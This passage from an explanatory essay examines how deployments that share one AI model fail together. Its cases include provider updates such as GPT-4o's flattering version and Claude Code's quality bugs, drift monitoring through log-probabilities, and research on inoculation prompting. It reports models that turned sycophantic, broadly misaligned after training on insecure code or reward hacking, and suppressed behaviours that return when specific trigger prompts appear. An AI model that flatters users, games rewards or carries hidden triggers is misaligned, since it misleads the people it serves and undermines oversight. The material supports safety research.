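It is unclear whether operators who used "chatgpt-4o-latest" received the faulty version. This alias gave developers the model used in ChatGPT, as Willison explains, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* said that it continued to point to the most recent ChatGPT model. If it did so throughout those days, these operators received the faulty version. If OpenAI updated the alias later than the app, as Neowin's report suggests, some or all of them may have avoided it. So the bank and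 the tutoring company could both have told their customers that they used GPT-4o when only one of them was exposed to the fault.

OpenAI caught another fault sooner. In June 2025, it withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI had meant the update to improve the length of answers, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

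### How one personality changed the others

A provider can also spread a habit while trying to make its model more varied. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to training for "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. OpenAI reported that mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and mentions of gremlins by 52 percent. They rose further with GPT-5.4.

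The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it. Part of the difference came from the personality's system prompt, which included instructions to use playful language. OpenAI then examined its training and found that, in 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't.

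OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let *y* be a mention of a goblin, *x* an input with the Nerdy prompt and *x*′ an input without it. A small training step that rewards *y* changes the shared weights Φ by

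$$\Delta\Phi = \eta R\,\nabla\log p(y \mid x)$$

where η is the step size, *R* is the reward and ∇ gives the direction in which the weights must move to make *y* more likely. The effect on the other input is approximately

$$\Delta\log p(y \mid x') \approx \eta R\,\nabla\log p(y \mid x')\cdot\nabla\log p(y \mid x)$$

This product is positive if the model uses much the same weights to mention goblins in both settings. Adding the same amount to the logarithms of two probabilities multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. A fivefold increase might raise the share of responses that mention goblins from 2 to 10 percent with the prompt and from 0.02 to 0.1 percent without it. The increase without the prompt would be hard to notice in any one person's conversations, but it would affect far more people.

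Later training could also reinforce the habit, because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training examples, and those examples contained creature words. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so removing the prompt was not enough to remove the habit.

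OpenAI didn't report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so other parts of the training may have contributed to the increase. Its figures cover only its own products, so they don't measure how often operators' customers saw goblins mentioned. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding tool, but an operator using its own prompt might have had to add a similar instruction.

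Mentioning goblins is a harmless habit, and a harmful one might spread less easily because providers test for harm and train against it. But training a model to perform a personality changes the weights even for users who never choose that personality. The more personalities a provider trains into one model, the more chances there are for something learned for one setting to appear in others.

### Faults that reach only some requests

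Some provider faults affect only part of a model's traffic. From August 5 to September 4, 2025, a bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, with a greater effect in the last week. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5, and also affected Opus 3, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). The affected services included Anthropic's own apps and its API. If the bank and the tutor had both used Sonnet 4, one could have received a bad answer moments before the other received a good one.

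In spring 2026, three separate changes affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and causes.

| Change | Active in 2026 | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | People using Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | People who returned to a session after more than an hour |
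| Instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 to April 20 | People using Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, to save money when someone resumed a session. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between uses of tools and no more than 100 in most final answers. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but in a broader set of tests run later, performance fell by 3 percent on one test.

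Anthropic says the changes together looked like a broad and inconsistent decline because they reached different people at different times. Fortune (2026) reported that users became angry and that some told the company they had canceled their subscriptions. An auditor who grouped complaints by how similar they sounded would have been misled here, where separate causes looked like one vague problem, and also in Grok's case, where a single code change produced replies that looked unrelated.

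None of the three changes affected the API, but the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents, was affected, and so were operators who had built products with it. Two companies using the same version of Claude could therefore have had different experiences depending on which Anthropic software they used with it.

Most of these partial faults lasted longer than the one in GPT-4o, where OpenAI released and withdrew the update in about five days. The first bug in 2025 lasted a month and the deleted reasoning about two weeks, though the instruction to write shorter answers lasted only about four days. A few cases can't establish a rule, and the faults also differed in severity. But complaints about a fault that affects everyone arrive together, while Anthropic found the early reports in 2026 hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

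From January 10 to February 4, 2026, OpenAI also mistakenly reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at ChatGPT's "Extended" setting. Changes like this might have a less obvious effect on safety. In Kaplan's experiments, reasoning hid most of the harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had created. If the same happens in commercial models, a provider that turned reasoning off by default could expose such tendencies in many products on the same day. A smaller reduction would probably matter less, since a few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change in Kaplan's model.

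### What outside monitoring can detect

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large differences on several tasks. They also checked how often one version disagreed with itself when asked again, since ordinary randomness could otherwise look like a change in the model. Kaplan cites two figures for this self-disagreement, 2.8 and 7.0 percent.

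Their study became a standard reference for "drift", meaning a change in a model's behavior over time. But as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the versions it compared were openly different, so it didn't catch a provider altering a fixed version. Kaplan separately criticizes this study and later ones for not stating how small a change they could have detected. One of the later studies tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single API name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

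Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper way to look for changes. They send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They then compare the average log-probability of each token in two sets of requests:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of different tokens that appear, and the two averages for token *i* come from the earlier and later requests. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

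The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular company, every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if *S* was far above its usual level and exceeded 1, which corresponds to token probabilities typically changing by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten companies, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. An operator that downloads such a model can keep it unchanged, but one that rents it from a hosting company may not be able to. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, two hosts said they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

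The researchers detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation, in which the study's average rate would have produced about six. This is good evidence that OpenAI's versions were more stable than most, though smaller changes could have gone undetected. On Microsoft's Azure service, which also sells OpenAI's models, the researchers detected a change in a GPT-4o model between June and December 2025. They found none in OpenAI's own August 2024 snapshot over the same months.

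A detected change doesn't mean that a model became more harmful. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and one of the suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how a host decoded tokens. An auditor would need to test the model's behavior after each detected change, ideally in several operators' products at once.

The method also requires the provider to return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't return them. Auditors can still compare written answers, but that costs more. Abraham and Bucknall also found that the terms of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or competitive uses, which could include such comparisons.

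## Would more varied deployments be safer?

Suppose a thousand deployments each have a 0.1 percent chance of a serious failure this year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If they always fail together, the chance of any failure is only 0.1 percent, but if one fails, all thousand do. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. The table also includes a case in between, where the deployments run on five unrelated models and all 200 on the same model fail together.

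| How the 1,000 deployments fail | Chance of at least one failure | Most likely number if any fail | Average of the squared number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1 | 2 |
| In five independent groups of 200 | 0.5% | 200 | About 200 |
| All together | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Which row is worst depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. Customers can use another bank if one bank's agent fails, but not if every bank's agent fails on the same day, so harm there grows faster than the number of failures. If it grows with the square of that number, as in the last column, failing together is about 500 times worse than failing independently.

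But independent failures are more dangerous than shared ones if a single failure is catastrophic, for example because one agent helps somebody release a dangerous pathogen. A second such failure adds little harm, so the risk depends mainly on the chance of at least one failure, which is about 630 times higher when deployments fail independently.

Every row assumes the same failure rate for each deployment. In practice, changes that add variety often change that rate too.

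### Two firms and one good applicant

A shared model can make results worse even when nothing goes wrong with it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the applicant it ranks highest among those still available.

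In an invented example, one of three applicants is worth hiring. A firm's own evaluator puts that person first 50 percent of the time and otherwise ranks all three at random. The algorithm works the same way but puts that person first 70 percent of the time.

| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring the good applicant | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 45.8% | 91.7% |
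| Both use the algorithm | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 54.2% with the algorithm, 40.8% without | 95.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. When the shared ranking puts the good applicant last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second evaluator would have judged the applicant independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt and that would leave both worse off.

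The loss is limited in many cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves, for a more general version of the model, that firms choosing selfishly still get at least half of the best achievable total value. The proof requires each source of advice to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. An AI model with a systematic bias can violate that condition, and the guarantee weakens as the violation grows, so it offers the least protection against the shared faults that matter most here.

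The hiring result applies when a second deployment gives someone a second chance, as when a customer refused by one bank applies to another. It has little bearing on the bank's agent and the tutor, because they never judge the same case.

### Can more fine-tunes remove a blind spot?

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. The answer depends on why the models fail.

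If a failure comes from randomness in training, retraining with new random seeds can help. Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of every model failing then shrinks exponentially with the number of models, provided that each model is accurate enough and that training with a fixed seed usually gives the same answer on different datasets. The second condition requires a lot of data, so they think it is usually more practical to train each model on a separate part of a larger dataset.

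Training with new random seeds doesn't help if the failure comes from missing data. Suppose a group makes up one person in 10,000 and the dataset describes 10,000 people. The dataset has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from the group, and every model trained on it may then make the same mistake about them. The dataset would have to describe about 46,000 people to reduce that chance to 1 percent.

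Cohen and colleagues also consider fine-tunes of a shared pretrained model *B*. If each fine-tune fails on some input with probability *q*_B, then for *k* fine-tunes

$$\mathbb{E}[q_B^k] \ge (\mathbb{E}[q_B])^k$$

The left side is the probability that all of them fail if they share one pretrained model, and the right side is the probability if each starts from a separate one. Suppose one pretrained model in ten has a flaw that gives each of its fine-tunes a 90 percent chance of failing on a certain input, while fine-tunes of the other models never fail on it. The probability that five fine-tunes all fail on that input is then 5.9 percent if they share one pretrained model, and about 6 in a million if they come from five separate ones.

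That comparison is too favorable to separate models because it assumes their blind spots are independent, while the leaderboard studies found that separately trained models share many errors. The theory also covers only yes-or-no classification, and Cohen and colleagues leave text generation to future work. But the theory explains why a thousand operators can't expect to remove a flaw in the shared weights just by each fine-tuning the model again.

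### What uniformity makes easier

A provider can test one model far more thoroughly than it can test a thousand. Suppose testers can run a million prompts, and a fault appears on one prompt in 100,000. If all deployments are identical, the testers have a 99.995 percent chance of seeing the fault. If they have to split the prompts evenly among a thousand fine-tunes, each with its own equally rare fault, each fine-tune gets only 1,000 prompts and the testers will find about 10 of the 1,000 faults.

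A shared model is also easier to repair. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a day because it controlled the one model that users shared. If the same flaw had existed in a thousand private fine-tunes, each operator would have had to notice it, retrain and test again, and some probably never would have.

These advantages depend on testers looking for the right fault. OpenAI's release tests didn't measure sycophancy, so running more of them wouldn't have caught it.

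Variety can also raise the failure rate. Ordinary fine-tuning usually weakens refusals. If a thousand operators each fine-tuned the model, and this raised each product's chance of failure from 0.1 to 1 percent, the expected number of failures would rise from one to ten, even if the failures were independent. If a single failure would be catastrophic, it would be better for every operator to use the safest available version.

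### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

The most obvious way to get variety is to use models from several companies. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by repeating Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with AI in place of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each model write the missile-interceptor program in three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

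On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

Most of the joint failures came from one mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues' totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs shared the fault that caused 419 of the joint failures, and it appeared in all three languages.

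The researchers then formed every group of three programs and took a majority vote within each. Average failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This was a useful improvement, but the average would have been about 0.3 if the programs had failed independently. Voting removed failures caused by faults that only one program had, including most of the worst program's 10,469 failures. When two of the three programs shared the circle mistake, they outvoted the third.

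Using different agent systems reduced the overlap in failures only slightly. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 percent of same-system pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of pairs from different systems. None of the 11 Codex programs failed, so on this task choosing the most reliable system would have worked better than mixing them. But the test used one specification and only 21 programs ever failed, so the ranking of the systems might not hold elsewhere.

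Mixing model families removes some shared causes of failure. A faulty update from one provider, or a flaw in one set of weights, can't directly reach a product that runs on another company's model. But different models can still make the same mistakes because of similar training data or a confusing specification. Nogueira and colleagues' programming experiment is consistent with this, since voting achieved less than half of its possible benefit even when the models differed. The bank and the tutor don't vote on each other's answers, so mixing models would only limit how many such products fail at once.

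### Five personas, one set of weights

A cheaper option is to keep one model and give each deployment a different personality. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for sets of personas that would make a model's answers as varied as possible. Their software turns each persona's description into a vector, then picks five personas so that the two closest vectors are as far apart as possible. In the most effective version, a language model first writes new personas unlike those already in the collection.

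Moon and colleagues had a Gemma model suggest unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tin can. Their measure of variety was 1.42 with no persona, 1.54 with random personas and 2.53 with the specially written ones, which is 78.8 percent higher than with no persona. About 98 percent of the answers remained valid.

This shows that personas can vary a model's outputs, but not that they remove any common cause of failure, because the weights stayed the same and the researchers didn't count shared failures. Tieman and Markou found that differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors once they controlled for deeper patterns in the text. Varied personas may be more useful for testing, since an auditor could run one model under many of them to look for faults that appear only in certain contexts.

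### Slower updates and separate tests

In a staged release, the provider gives an update to a few deployments first and checks for failures before updating the rest. Suppose an update causes products that almost never failed to start failing on 30 percent of days, and the provider first releases it to 10 of 1,000 products. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the ten fails on the first day, before the other 990 receive the update.

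Staging works less well for faults that need a particular trigger. If the fault affects only 20 of the 1,000 products, there is an 82 percent chance that none of them is among the first ten. The provider also has to recognize the failure, and OpenAI's small trial of its flattering model didn't reveal the problem.

Keeping a product on a fixed version of the model (a snapshot) also limits a faulty update's reach, but it delays repairs. If 600 of 1,000 products stay on a snapshot with a known jailbreak, a repair in the newest version protects only the other 400. Both measures reduce the reach of one common cause of failure, the provider's updates, but neither removes a flaw that was already in every version.

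Testing each fine-tune before use addresses damage done by the fine-tuning, but the test has to resemble the product's real work. The loan assistant, for example, kept most of its general refusals but stopped refusing requests for unfair lending altogether. Dubiński and colleagues note that GPT-4o models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on ordinary prompts and 65 percent of the time on prompts that resembled coding tasks. They also cite an experiment in which safety training removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tests of agents. So the bank should test its agent with the tools and formats that customers will use.

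A standard test can itself become a common cause of failure. If a thousand operators rely on the same questions, a fault those questions miss can end up in all their products. Each operator therefore also needs some tests of its own.

### Explaining away bad data

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. If the inference account of emergent misalignment is right, this should reduce the harm, because the instruction provides an explanation for the bad examples other than the assistant's character.

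In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When every training example began with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the prompt was removed, but still often used capitals.

The researchers suspect that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. In a simplified version, if the model gives the training answer a probability *p*, training changes the model in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose a model would write insecure code 5 percent of the time normally and 90 percent of the time when asked to. The instruction then reduces 1 − *p* from 0.95 to 0.10.

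The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular taste in art. Including the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases. The models learned the narrow task anyway, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. An operator who wants secure code would have to fix the training data.

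In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model entirely on programs that cheat by passing only the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. But the wording could matter a great deal. In an experiment on sycophancy, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

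The method has also been used outside small experiments. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Anthropic's production training in which the method reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

### When the old behavior comes back

Inoculation often makes the bad behavior conditional instead of removing it. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues included 90 training examples in which the assistant's answers matched Hitler's biography, all in the same unusual format. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31 percent of answers when the question used that format. Most of the models inoculated with the training prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely or never did so without a system prompt. When the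 researchers put the training prompt back, the rate rose to almost 100 percent. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the behavior back in some models.

A model inoculated against insecure code was misaligned especially often under a system prompt that told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post. That wording closely matches the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies. The original GPT-4.1 didn't become misaligned under the same prompt.

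The triggers are partly predictable. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts recover more of the suppressed behavior when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the training prompt produced. Similarity between internal states predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. After the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, every cue related to the training prompts raised misalignment, although the same cues had made no difference before the fine-tuning.

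Several changes reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions. When later given the training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the examples, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the examples also helped with a DeepSeek model.

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter that already has the bad trait. They attach it during training and discard it afterward, so training pushes the new adapter less toward the trait. This works even for behavior that a prompt can't bring out, such as hate speech that the model refuses to write. The simplest version of the method created fewer and weaker accidental triggers, but it also retained less of what the training was supposed to teach. The uncertainty across their nine experiments was large.

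In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used the inoculation prompt on all the training examples except a small clean set, which they paired with many different ordinary prompts. The clean examples were 5 percent of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. In all three experiments with harmful advice, the models became less misaligned than with standard inoculation. An explicit request could still bring out the bad behavior, and mislabeling bad examples as clean made it more common under ordinary prompts.

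Inoculation makes bad data less likely to activate a harmful tendency in the shared weights, so unlike a new persona, it acts on a common failure mechanism. But it could also create a new common cause of failure. If a thousand operators copied the same one-line inoculation prompt, their fine-tuned models might all react to the same words, and a popular system prompt that happened to resemble it could trigger bad behavior in many products at once.

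Passwords might reduce that risk. In one extension of their work, Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models to show the bad behavior only when the inoculation prompt included a password, and wrong passwords brought out much less of it. If each operator chose a different password and filtered it out of users' messages, the fine-tunes would be less likely to share a trigger.
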